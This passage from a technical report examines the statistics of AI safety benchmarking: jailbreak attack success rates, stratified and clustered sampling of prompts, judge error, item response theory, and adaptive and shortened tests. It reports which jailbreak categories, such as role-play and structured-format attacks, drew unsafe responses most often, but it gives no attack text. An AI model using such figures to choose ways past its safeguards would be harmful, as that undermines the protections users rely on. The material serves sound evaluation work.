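On the plain seeds, differences between types of harm account for only about 3.6% of the variance in outcomes. Under attack, the rates are closer together and the share falls to 0.4%, so stratifying by harm would barely improve the precision of a jailbreak ASR. A single system's rates may vary more by type of harm than these averages do, and stratifying would then help more.

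Attack labels look somewhat more useful. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request in a structured format 32.8%. The rates for four other categories were between 12.0% and 14.9%. Maple and colleagues don't publish how many prompts each category had. But if the first two categories made up a quarter of the prompts and the rest averaged 13.5%, the result would match the overall rate, and the difference between the two groups would account for about 5% of the variance. Sampling by attack type would remove that variance, which would improve a 300-prompt test about as much as adding 17 prompts.

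Grouping items by predicted outcome can work better than grouping them by topic. Fogliato and colleagues recommend using the predicted chance that the model gets each item right. On their image datasets, the gain in precision over a simple random draw ranged from nothing to tenfold.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea on language models in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. They had a small model answer each question ten times, then sorted the questions into five strata by how much the answers differed in meaning. On 3,000 general-knowledge questions, proportional allocation had 91.4% of the mean squared error of a random draw. Neyman allocation had 83.7% with variances estimated from the small model and 82.8% with the true variances. The gap between the last two figures is probably noise, since the estimated variances did better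 than the true ones at one sample size. Reducing the error to 83.7% is equivalent to adding about 58 prompts to a randomly drawn test of 300.

Liu and colleagues used only questions with checkable answers, and none of their benchmarks tests refusal. A safety tester with a response matrix could group prompts by how many earlier models failed them.

### Separate rates for each type of harm

A tester may still want to stratify by harm to report a rate for each type, but this takes far more prompts. Dividing 300 prompts among eleven types gives about 27 each, and at an ASR of 20% the 95% margin of error is then 15 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 246 prompts per type, or about 2,700 in all. If a model refuses all 27 prompts of one type, the Wilson interval for its ASR on that type still extends to 12.5%.

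Neyman allocation makes this worse because it takes prompts away from the types that models usually refuse, which can be the most serious ones. For example, indiscriminate weapons had the second-lowest unsafe rate on the plain seeds. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets a minimum sample for every stratum, which would prevent such types from getting too few prompts. The weights keep the overall ASR correct when the minimum changes the mix of prompts.

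Maple and colleagues do not publish each system's rates by type of harm, partly because each type has only 24 seeds and partly because they cannot yet account for the judge's errors in the margins of error.

### Many versions of one request

Stratified sampling takes some prompts from every group. Taking many prompts from a few groups instead reduces precision, as Qiu found when drawing forty SWE-bench Verified tasks from only two repositories. Drawing five tasks from each of eight repositories made the standard deviation of the score 4% lower than with forty random tasks.

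Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found something similar in HELM, a general benchmark with 16 core scenarios such as question answering and summarisation. Changing which scenarios were included could easily change the ranking of 37 models, but using a tenth of the examples in each scenario barely changed it. For their shortened version, they sampled evenly from the datasets within each scenario, as Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) describe in *tinyBenchmarks*. Perlitz and colleagues advise covering each source of variation as widely as possible, rather than running every combination of a few prompts and examples.

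In a jailbreak benchmark, the versions of one seed form a cluster, and the design effect from the previous section, $1+(m-1)r_s$, measures how much information this clustering loses. Here $r_s$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between seeds. With $r_s = 0.3$, as assumed in that section, all 2,904 combinations of MLCommons seeds and attacks carry as much information about harmful requests in general as 726 unrelated prompts. Running all 2,904 would still give the exact ASR on the benchmark.

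The 0.3 is only an illustration, but Miller's results for translated questions imply a similar figure. In MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, treating the translations of a problem as a cluster made the standard error 1.88 times as large. This corresponds to a design effect of about 3.5 and an intraclass correlation of 0.28. Jailbreaks may change a request more than translation changes a maths problem, which would make the correlation lower.

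A short test can avoid the information loss from reusing seeds by using each seed once. With 264 seeds and eleven attacks, the tester can randomly assign 24 seeds to each attack and send the same 264 prompts to every model. That is 9% of the 2,904 prompts needed to pair every seed with every attack. If results for the same seed under different attacks have a correlation of 0.3, the smaller set still provides 36% as much information about how models respond to new requests.

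If a test does repeat seeds, the tester can calculate a clustered standard error from the results. With $y_i$ equal to 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, Miller's formula amounts to

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{s}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in s}(y_i-\hat a)\Bigr)^2},$$

where the inner sum runs over the versions of seed $s$. To compare two models, replace $y_i$ with the difference between their outcomes on prompt $i$, and $\hat a$ with the average difference.

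Clusters also weaken the evidence from a test with no failures. A model with a true ASR of 1% has a 5% chance of refusing all 297 prompts if they are unrelated. If they are instead eleven versions each of 27 seeds, and the correlation is again 0.3, the chance rises to about 29% under a beta-binomial model, in which each seed has its own ASR. Using the design effect to treat the 297 prompts as 74 independent ones would give 48%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against putting such an "effective" sample size into an exact formula and recommends modelling the clusters directly.

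### Only eleven attacks

The prompts are also clustered by attack, which limits what a tester can conclude about attacks not included in the test. Under the split assumed above, with a quarter of the prompts at about 34% and the rest at 13.5%, ASRs would vary between attacks with a standard deviation of about 9 points. The average over eleven randomly chosen attacks would have a standard error of about 2.7 points from the choice of attacks, regardless of the number of seeds. The choice of 264 seeds would contribute a separate standard error of only about 1.3 points, so using more seeds would hardly help.

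Even the 2.7-point figure assumes a random sample of attacks, which MLCommons did not have. Maple and colleagues chose published attacks to cover the categories of a taxonomy, then picked the settings that worked best on three development models. One of those models, Qwen2.5-7B, was also among the eight systems tested, so its rise under attack may be overstated. They left one of the twelve attacks they implemented out of the results because the judge could not handle it properly.

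Statistical corrections also work poorly with so few clusters. When Qiu drew maths problems from only ten templates and computed 95% intervals by resampling whole templates, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time.

An attack that raises every model's ASR equally doesn't change their ranking, but the MLCommons results suggest that attacks affect models differently. Under attack, unsafe rates fell for three large models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6), rose by 3.3 points for GPT-OSS 120B, and rose far more on average for the smaller models. A different selection of attacks could therefore change the ranking.

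Even slight differences of this kind matter when clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models on a test with about 859 questions in each of 14 school and university subjects. The intraclass correlation of the differences between two models had a median of only 0.001, but with clusters of that size the design effect is about 1.9.

### The sample behind the judge's error rates

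Maple and colleagues checked their automated judge against 859 labelled responses, which came from only 15 seed requests, about 57 each. The judge probably makes similar errors on responses to the same request, so these responses provide less evidence than 859 independent ones would. The judge rated 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe.

The judge cannot have flagged 37.9% of safe responses across the whole benchmark. If it had, and had also flagged most of the unsafe ones, every measured unsafe rate would be at least 37.9%, but even the most successful attack category reached only 35.7%. The labelled responses must have been harder to judge than most, so testers cannot use these error rates to correct the published ASRs.

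Maple and colleagues consider the judge stable enough for relative grades, since some of its errors affect all systems alike. They also warn that its errors may vary with the system and the format of its responses. If so, the errors would not fully cancel out in a ranking.

### Seeds chosen by how models responded

How MLCommons chose its seeds also affects the ASR. Each seed had to draw an unsafe response from at least two of twelve screening models, and MLCommons gave priority to prompts that most of the models handled safely. Two reviewers then chose the final seeds from 75 candidates for each type of harm, favouring short, direct requests that would be easy to turn into jailbreaks.

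Every seed therefore had an unsafe rate of at least 16.7% on the twelve screening models. On the eight systems in the final test, the rate for plain seeds was 11.08%, and for violent crimes it was 1.56%, or three responses out of 192. The models in the final test may have been safer. Some seeds may also have passed the screening because of a chance response or a judging error, and these would tend to look safer on a second run.

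Screening like this can greatly overstate the ASR on the original set. Suppose 10% of prompts pass the screening, and a model complies with 15% of those and 1% of the rest. Its ASR is 15% on the screened set but 2.4% on the original one. Weighting cannot correct this, because the sample contains no results from the other 90% of prompts.

Screening does less harm to a ranking, and may even make it more precise, because it removes many prompts on which all the models behave alike. A tester who needs both the ranking and the ASR can treat the rejected prompts as a separate stratum, sample a few dozen of them, and give that stratum its full weight in the estimate.

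## How does item response theory find the most informative prompts?

Dropping the prompts on which all models behave alike is a crude way to make a test more precise. Item response theory (IRT), which psychometricians developed for exams, goes further by calculating how much each prompt helps place a given model on a scale from unsafe to safe. A tester can then keep the prompts that help most.

### A curve for each prompt

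Spagliardi and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues both use the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL. It gives each model an ability $\theta$, which on a harmful-request test means its tendency to respond safely. Each item $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, and the probability of a safe response is

$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty responds safely half the time. Discrimination, $a_j$, measures how steep the curve is around that point. If $a_j = 1$, the chance of a safe response rises from 27% to 73% as ability goes from one unit below the difficulty to one unit above it. If $a_j = 2$, it rises from 12% to 88%.

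The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Its unit is arbitrary too. Testers usually set both by assuming that abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a model with ability 0 is average for the group used to fit the curves.

### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how much one response to an item narrows down a model's ability. In the 2PL it is

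$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\bigl(1 - P_j(\theta)\bigr).$$

Information is highest when the outcome is hardest to predict, at $P_j = 0.5$, and it grows with the square of the discrimination. If a model's responses to different items are independent once we know its ability, the information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j I_j(\theta)}}.$$

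The table compares three kinds of item for a model with ability 0.

| Discrimination | Difficulty | Chance of a safe response | Information per item | Standard error with 25 items | Items needed for a standard error of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 2% | 0.07 | 0.75 | about 350 |

If the item in the second row is typical, 25 well-chosen items give as much information as 100 typical ones. The chance of ranking two models with abilities of −0.25 and 0.25 in the wrong order is about 4% with the 25 chosen items and 19% with 25 typical ones.

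The third kind of item provides very little information about an average model, but it would provide the full 1.00 about a model with ability 2. The best items therefore depend on which models the tester wants to tell apart.

Adding up the items' information overstates the total when the items have something in common besides the ability they measure. *Enough is enough*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this is true of real benchmark items and scales down the total accordingly. The total for eleven jailbreak versions of one seed would probably need a large reduction.

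### Fitting the curves

Calibration means estimating the item parameters from a response matrix. The tester doesn't know the models' abilities either, so both have to come from the same data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use marginal maximum likelihood, which treats each ability as a random draw from a standard normal distribution with density $\varphi$. It looks for the item parameters that maximise

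$$\prod_m \int \Bigl[\prod_j P_j(\theta)^{x_{mj}}\bigl(1-P_j(\theta)\bigr)^{1-x_{mj}}\Bigr]\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where $x_{mj}$ is 1 if model $m$ responded safely to item $j$ and 0 if it didn't. The usual algorithm alternates between two steps. It works out which abilities are plausible for each model given the current curves, and then refits each curve to those abilities.

### Scoring a new model

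Once calibration is done, the item parameters stay fixed and a new model needs to answer only some of the items. Both groups estimate its ability as the most probable value given its responses and a standard normal prior. That value solves

$$\hat\theta = \sum_j a_j\bigl(x_j - P_j(\hat\theta)\bigr),$$

where the sum runs over the items the model answered. Spagliardi and colleagues give its standard error as

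$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sum_j I_j(\hat\theta)}}.$$

The 1 comes from the prior and matters mainly when the test is very short.

Each response counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, so a safe response at $a_j = 2$ counts twice as much as one at $a_j = 1$. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI tests should state what they mean by capability, notes that two models with the same raw score can therefore get different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different discriminations.

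A test that is precise for average models can be imprecise for the safest ones. Suppose a model refuses all 25 items of the first kind in the table. Its raw ASR is 0%, and its estimated ability is 1.68 with a standard error of 0.49, compared with 0.20 for a model whose ability is near 0. Without the prior, the estimate would be infinite. The tester would need harder prompts to estimate this model's ability more precisely.

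### Turning an ability back into an ASR

The fitted curves imply an ASR for any ability:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P_j(\theta).$$

The sum covers all $N$ items in the full set, including those the new model never saw.

In a hypothetical large benchmark, 70% of prompts have discrimination 1 and difficulty −2, 20% have discrimination 2 and difficulty 0, and 10% have discrimination 2 and difficulty 2. A model with ability 0 has an ASR of 28% on the whole benchmark. If the tester picks 25 prompts from the group with difficulty 0, the model will comply with about half of them, so the raw ASR will be far too high. But the ability estimate from those prompts has a standard error of 0.20, which converts to about 3.5 percentage points of ASR on the whole benchmark. With 25 random prompts, the standard error would be 9 points, and reducing it to 3.5 would take about 160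 prompts.

This calculation assumes that the 2PL is correct and that the tester knows every item parameter exactly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rely less on the formula. They fit a spline (a flexible curve) to data from the calibration models, whose full scores they already have, to predict a model's full score from its estimated ability and its raw score on the short test. The spline can correct for errors where the 2PL fits poorly, if new models resemble the calibration models.

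The ability scale also stretches out the differences between very safe models. On 1,000 red-team prompts from Anthropic, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models that respond safely 95.7% and 99.9% of the time can be nearly five units apart, but the evidence for that gap is still about 43 unsafe responses compared with one, which a simple count would also show.

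### One short test for every model

A static short test has to work for models of different abilities. Spagliardi and colleagues tried adding up each item's information over all the calibration models and keeping the items with the highest totals. This method can select many items that suit one group of models and few that suit the rest.

Their alternative, Marginal Fisher, builds the test one item at a time. At each step, it adds the item that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors,

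$$\sum_m \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{j \in S} I_j(\theta_m)}},$$

where $S$ is the set of items chosen so far plus the candidate.

For example, suppose three calibration models have ability 0 and one has ability 2, and every item has discrimination 2 and a difficulty of either 0 or 2. Total information is 3.07 for an item with difficulty 0 and 1.21 for an item with difficulty 2, so ranking by totals would select every item with difficulty 0 before any with difficulty 2. Marginal Fisher also starts with an item of difficulty 0, after which the models' standard errors add up to 6.8. A second item with difficulty 0 would lower the sum to 4.8, but one with difficulty 2 would lower it to 3.9, so Marginal Fisher picks the item with difficulty 2 next.

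This procedure is greedy, meaning it picks the best next item without checking every possible set. Spagliardi and colleagues also tried a version that takes items in turn from four difficulty bands, so the test covers the whole range.

Selecting prompts carefully can help more when their discriminations vary widely. To measure this variation, Spagliardi and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the fitted discriminations by their mean. The ratio was 0.92 on AIR-Bench 2024 and 0.61 on HarmBench, but only 0.46 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 prompts. Some of this variation is estimation error, so the ratio may overstate how much careful selection can help.

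### A different test for each model

An adaptive test chooses prompts for one model at a time. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted the method from computerised exams, and Spagliardi and colleagues later applied it to safety benchmarks. Their procedure, Fluid Benchmarking, works as follows:

1. Start from an ability estimate, usually 0.
2. Find the unused item with the most information at that estimate and send it to the model.
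3. Score the response and re-estimate the ability from all responses so far.
4. Repeat until the model has answered a set number of items, or until the standard error is small enough.

Suppose the item bank has items with discrimination 2 at every difficulty. The model first gets an item with difficulty 0. If it responds safely, its estimated ability rises to 0.52, with a standard error of 0.75. The next item has a difficulty of about 0.5. An unsafe response would lower the estimate to 0.16, and a safe one would raise it to 0.90.

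Hofmann and colleagues tested the procedure on models during pretraining, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text. They calibrated six general benchmarks on 102 models, then scored 61 to 94 saved checkpoints from each of six other models. They measured the error in using a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another test of the same capability. They also measured how much scores jumped between successive checkpoints, relative to the overall change during training. Lower values are better on both measures.

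| Measure | Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in rank | Random items, raw score | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| | Random items, ability estimate | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Jumps between checkpoints | Random items, raw score | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Random items, ability estimate | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
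| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

At every test length, more than half of the improvement in predicted ranks came from using ability estimates instead of raw scores. Adaptive selection did more to reduce the variation in scores from one checkpoint to the next, especially on longer tests. It also avoided mislabelled questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. A 100-item test of general knowledge contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions with random selection and 0.01 with Fluid Benchmarking.

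Adaptive testing is well suited to pretraining because a model goes from near-random answers to competent ones, and no fixed set of questions works throughout. Finished chat models may differ much less in how safely they respond, so adaptive testing may help less with them.

Hofmann and colleagues also tried stopping the test once the standard error fell below the average ability gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. On one benchmark this took about 20 items early in training and over 80 midway through. That rule is too lenient for ranking neighbours, because two models exactly one average gap apart, each with a standard error equal to that gap, will come out in the wrong order about 24% of the time.

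Adaptive tests have two further drawbacks for a safety ranking. The judge has to score each response before the tester can choose the next prompt, which makes human judging slow. Models also get different prompts, so their raw ASRs are not comparable and the common shift no longer cancels in the difference between them. If calibration underestimates one prompt's difficulty, the error unfairly lowers the scores of only the models that got that prompt.

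### Thousands of prompts and few models

Unlike exams, AI benchmarks have many questions and relatively few models to answer them. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026) notes that high-stakes exams often need hundreds of responses to calibrate each item. Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 models from which to estimate 22,870 item parameters for SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions.

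For an item with a true discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, the standard error of the estimated discrimination would be about 0.5 with 29 models and 0.2 with 192, even if the tester knew every model's ability exactly. With 29 models, an estimate one standard error too high makes the item appear more than twice as informative as it is. A tester who keeps the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination out of several thousand will pick many whose estimates are too high by chance.

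The worst case is an item that happens to split the models perfectly. In the matrix of four models from the first section, models A and B pass item 3 while C and D fail it. If the models have abilities of 1.2, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.2 and the item's difficulty is 0, the likelihood of these four responses is 0.21 at a discrimination of 1, 0.77 at 5 and over 0.99 at 20. A steeper curve always fits these responses better, so the discrimination has no finite estimate. At a discrimination of 20, this one item would appear to provide as much information as 400 items with a discrimination of 1, based on only four responses.

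A prior on discrimination prevents this by making extreme values improbable. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), which calibrates scoring criteria for open-ended answers, uses a normal prior on the logarithm of discrimination, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. With that prior, the estimate for item 3 is about 1.3.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how much priors matter on safety benchmarks. They randomly split their models in half and fitted the 2PL to each half. Then they took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and looked up the same items in the other, repeating this for ten splits.

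| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without priors | Discrimination retained with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Information depends on the square of discrimination, so it falls by a larger proportion than discrimination does. If every item's discrimination shrank in the same proportion, the AdvBench items would have about 8% of their expected peak information without priors and 46% with them. Even with priors, the standard errors calculated from the first half would then be too small by a factor of about 1.5. The higher percentages with priors also don't prove that priors lead to better items, because a prior lowers inflated estimates in the first half, which raises the share retained even if the choice of items stays the same.

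Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, reached a similar conclusion from 18,000 simulated conditions based on six general benchmarks. Methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or abilities were far from normally distributed. Some classical methods could not handle the largest matrices. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites their finding that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well. It also follows their advice to simulate responses from the fitted model, refit the model to those responses and check whether it recovers the original parameters. Safety testers could run this check on any response matrix without sending more prompts.

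Sending each prompt to the same models many times does not solve the problem. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, explain that repeated runs reduce the noise in each model's results but add no new test-takers. They also warn that related models can violate the assumption of independence. Public leaderboards contain many such models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) calibrated a general-knowledge test on 1,000 models, and item difficulties estimated from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.992. But the models included only 50 combinations of base family and size. The paper describes this redundancy as harmless for item parameters, though close relatives appearing in both halves could explain some of the agreement. Assigning each family entirely to one half would be a stronger check.

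### How many parameters each prompt needs

The one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. The four-parameter model adds a floor $c_j$ and a ceiling $d_j$ to the 2PL:

$$P_j(\theta) = c_j + \frac{d_j - c_j}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}.$$

A floor might be appropriate if a lenient judge marks some harmful responses as safe, so that even a very unsafe model sometimes passes. A ceiling below 1 would mean that even the safest models sometimes fail. The three-parameter model has only the floor.

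Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared item response models with one to four parameters on eight safety benchmarks, using two standard criteria that weigh fit against the number of parameters. Two parameters scored better than one on all eight benchmarks under the Akaike criterion (AIC). Under the Bayesian criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters more heavily, one parameter scored better on seven. A third parameter improved the AIC only on HarmBench, possibly because of a lenient judge, and a fourth never helped.

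They chose a two-parameter model (2PL) despite the BIC, because likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination across items on every benchmark and the fitted values varied roughly tenfold. Some of that variation must be noise, given how much discrimination their items lost between halves. But items probably do differ in discrimination, and a one-parameter model could select them only by difficulty, so the 2PL with priors is a reasonable compromise.

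Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, found that using two or three parameters per item predicted responses no better than using one on 22 datasets, and suggest that they had too few models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used a neural network to fit four parameters for each of 41,871 items with responses from only 12 models, or one item parameter for every three responses. When they refitted it on random parts of the data, the discriminations correlated with the original ones at 0.74 to 0.82. Each refit used the same 12 models, so the correlations are little evidence of whether the estimates would hold for other models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) similarly criticizes Maia Polo and colleagues for estimating up to 15 separate abilities from 395 models.

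### Predicting difficulty from the text

Adding a prompt to a calibrated test normally means sending it to all the calibration models. Truong and colleagues avoid this with amortised calibration, which predicts a question's difficulty from its text alone. A language model converts each question into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its content. A linear formula then turns the embedding into a difficulty. Truong and colleagues fit the formula's weights to the responses of 172 models.

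The 22 datasets included AIR-Bench. Across all of them, the predicted difficulties fitted the responses about as well as difficulties estimated separately for each question, including for questions left out of the fitting.

Truong and colleagues then simulated adaptive tests. These needed on average 53% fewer questions than random selection to reach 95% reliability, and up to 86% fewer. For AIR-Bench, they report that 31 questions were enough. That figure doesn't fit the Rasch formula as they state it, in which each question provides at most 0.25 units of information. With standard normal abilities, 95% reliability takes about 19 units, or at least 76 questions. So 31 is a poor guide to how long a safety test should be.

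Zhou and colleagues had less success with text. When they replaced each item's identity with an embedding, their model's accuracy in predicting responses fell from 80.0% to 78.1%. They argue that questions with similar meanings can still behave differently as test items. The two results are compatible because Zhou's team tested items that already had responses, whereas amortised calibration is most useful for items that have none.

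A jailbreak prompt is harder to handle than a plain question because its embedding has to reflect both the request and the disguise. Truong and colleagues also predict only difficulty, so their method can find prompts of about the right difficulty for a model but cannot identify the most discriminating ones. *JE-IRT* (2025) learns both difficulty and discrimination from a question's meaning, but a safety tester would still need real responses to check that the prompts it rates as highly discriminating separate the models.

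## Do selection methods beat a random draw on general benchmarks?

Most methods for shortening benchmarks come from work on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. On those tests, the better methods beat a random draw when the new models resemble the models whose results were used to choose the items. When the new models are much stronger, nearly all the methods do worse than a random draw, some by a wide margin.

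### From thousands of questions to a hundred

*Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) studied six language classification benchmarks and found many pairs of questions on which confidence in the right answer was correlated across models. Its early selection method therefore uses one question, called an anchor point, to represent a whole group. Between 1 and 30 anchor points ranked 87 combinations of model and prompt more accurately than random questions did.

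Maia Polo and colleagues adapted the idea in tinyBenchmarks so that it needs only right-or-wrong results, or item parameters from an item response model. They grouped items that behaved alike into clusters, kept the item nearest the centre of each cluster and weighted it by the cluster's size. With 100 items per test, their best estimates were within about 2 points of the full score on average. Those 100 items are 0.7% of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. Across the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that combined six tests, 100 items per test is 2% of the total.

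Most of their methods still worked well when they calibrated on older models and tested on the newest quarter of the 395 models. For 40 models specialised in fields such as biology or finance, clusters based on right-or-wrong results gave larger errors, while clusters based on item parameters remained accurate. They warned that a rapid rise in capability could still cause errors, and advised testers to update the items periodically.

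Metabench (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) used results from more than 5,000 models. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) reports that metabench reduced the leaderboard to less than 3% of its size and still predicted scores reliably.

### Choosing the items and predicting the score

Each of these methods chooses a subset and then converts a model's results on it into an estimate of the full score. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, treat these as separate steps that a tester can mix freely. (Bowyer also co-wrote the 2025 paper on error bars for small tests.)

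| Method | Choice of items | Prediction of the full score |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | random | plain average |
| Anchor Points | one item per cluster of similar items | average weighted by cluster size |
| tinyBenchmarks | one item per cluster of similar item parameters | weighted average combined with the fitted item curves |
| metabench | most informative item in each band of ability | flexible regression |
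| Random draw with regression | random | ridge regression |

Ridge regression predicts a model's full score from its results $x_1, \dots, x_k$ on the chosen items as $w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i$. It finds the weights that minimise

$$\sum_m \Bigl(s_m - w_0 - \sum_{i} w_i x_{mi}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2,$$

where $s_m$ is the full score of calibration model $m$. The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a test with more items than calibration models would have infinitely many sets of weights that fit perfectly.

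A plain average gives every item the same weight, so an unusually hard subset lowers every model's estimate. Regression can correct much of this shared error, even when the subset is random. If calibration models that passed 40% of the subset usually passed about 50% of the full set, the regression will predict about 50% for a similar new model that also passes 40% of the subset.

### The 2025 reassessment

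Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In the first test, they randomly chose three quarters of the models for calibration and predicted the scores of the rest from 50 items. In the second, they calibrated on the weakest half of the models and predicted the scores of the strongest 30%. They repeated each test 100 times. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks, and includes results for 200 items.

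| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random draw, ridge regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random draws, ridge regression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
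| Random draw, bias-corrected | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Among similar models, adding ridge regression to a random draw reduced the error from 4.8 points to 2.9. Searching 10,000 random subsets for the best one reduced it only slightly further, to 2.7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the full score matters much more than choosing the items.

They also conclude that a plain average beats every method if it uses twice as many items. Their averages only partly support this. A plain average of 100 random items had an error of 3.3 points, worse than ridge regression on 50, and one of 200 items had an error of 2.1 points, the same as ridge regression on 100. Even so, a tester without existing results would have to run dozens of models on the full benchmark before using the regression, while doubling a 50-item test takes far less work.

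### Relevant items that don't repeat each other

Bowyer and colleagues found a larger benefit from choosing items carefully. Their method, minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), looks for items that track the full score without duplicating one another. It measures both with mutual information, $I(X,Y)$, which is how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The first item is the one with the most information about the full score $s$. Each later step adds the item with the highest value of

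$$\frac{I(x_i, s)}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} I(x_i, x_j)},$$

where $S$ is the set of items chosen so far. If two questions split the calibration models in exactly the same way, they are equally relevant, but once one is in the subset the other has a large denominator and is unlikely to follow.

The prediction step uses kernel ridge regression, which also accounts for pairs of items. Passing two particular items may be a stronger sign of a high score than their separate weights would suggest.

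The calibration used 30 models spread over the range of scores, and the method kept 10% of the items. On seven benchmarks from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, its mean absolute error was 1.54 points, compared with 2.80 for a random draw with a plain average. By the sampling formula, a random draw would need about 27% of the items to get the error that low. The method's rank correlation was 0.951, compared with 0.886 for the random draw, and it put 8.2% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 11.5%. It also had the lowest errors and best rankings with 5% subsets.

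Part of this gain comes from the regression. The best of 10,000 random subsets, also with kernel ridge regression, had an MAE of 1.86 points and a rank correlation of 0.922. It achieved about three quarters of the improvement in MAE but only about half of the improvement in ranking. Choosing the items therefore seems to matter more for ranking models than for estimating their scores, which would make sense if regression mainly removes an error that the models share.

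### When the new models are stronger

Bowyer and colleagues then repeated the test with stronger new models, again using subsets of 10% of the items. They took the 30 calibration models from either the weakest 50% or the weakest 70% of models, and tested only on the strongest 30%.

| Method | MAE, similar models | MAE, calibrated on weakest 50% | MAE, calibrated on weakest 70% | Rho, similar models | Rho, calibrated on weakest 50% | Rho, calibrated on weakest 70% |
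|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR, kernel ridge | 1.54 | 10.54 | 7.58 | 0.951 | 0.649 | 0.744 |
| Best of 10,000 random draws, kernel ridge | 1.86 | 10.38 | 7.59 | 0.922 | 0.752 | 0.769 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 1.85 | 3.67 | 3.43 | 0.920 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| Anchor Points | 3.77 | 9.04 | 7.52 | 0.871 | 0.829 | 0.840 |
| Random draw, plain average | 2.80 | 3.12 | 3.15 | 0.886 | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Random draw, bias-corrected | 2.38 | 2.89 | 2.85 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.884 |

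A plain random draw beat every method except the bias-corrected one at both estimating scores and ranking models. The bias-corrected method's lead could be chance, since its 95% intervals overlapped the random draw's on every measure. mRMR went from ranking models best to ranking them worst.

One cause is that mRMR favours items of medium difficulty, because those separate the calibration models best. Much stronger models pass nearly all of these items, so the subset is of little use for ranking them.

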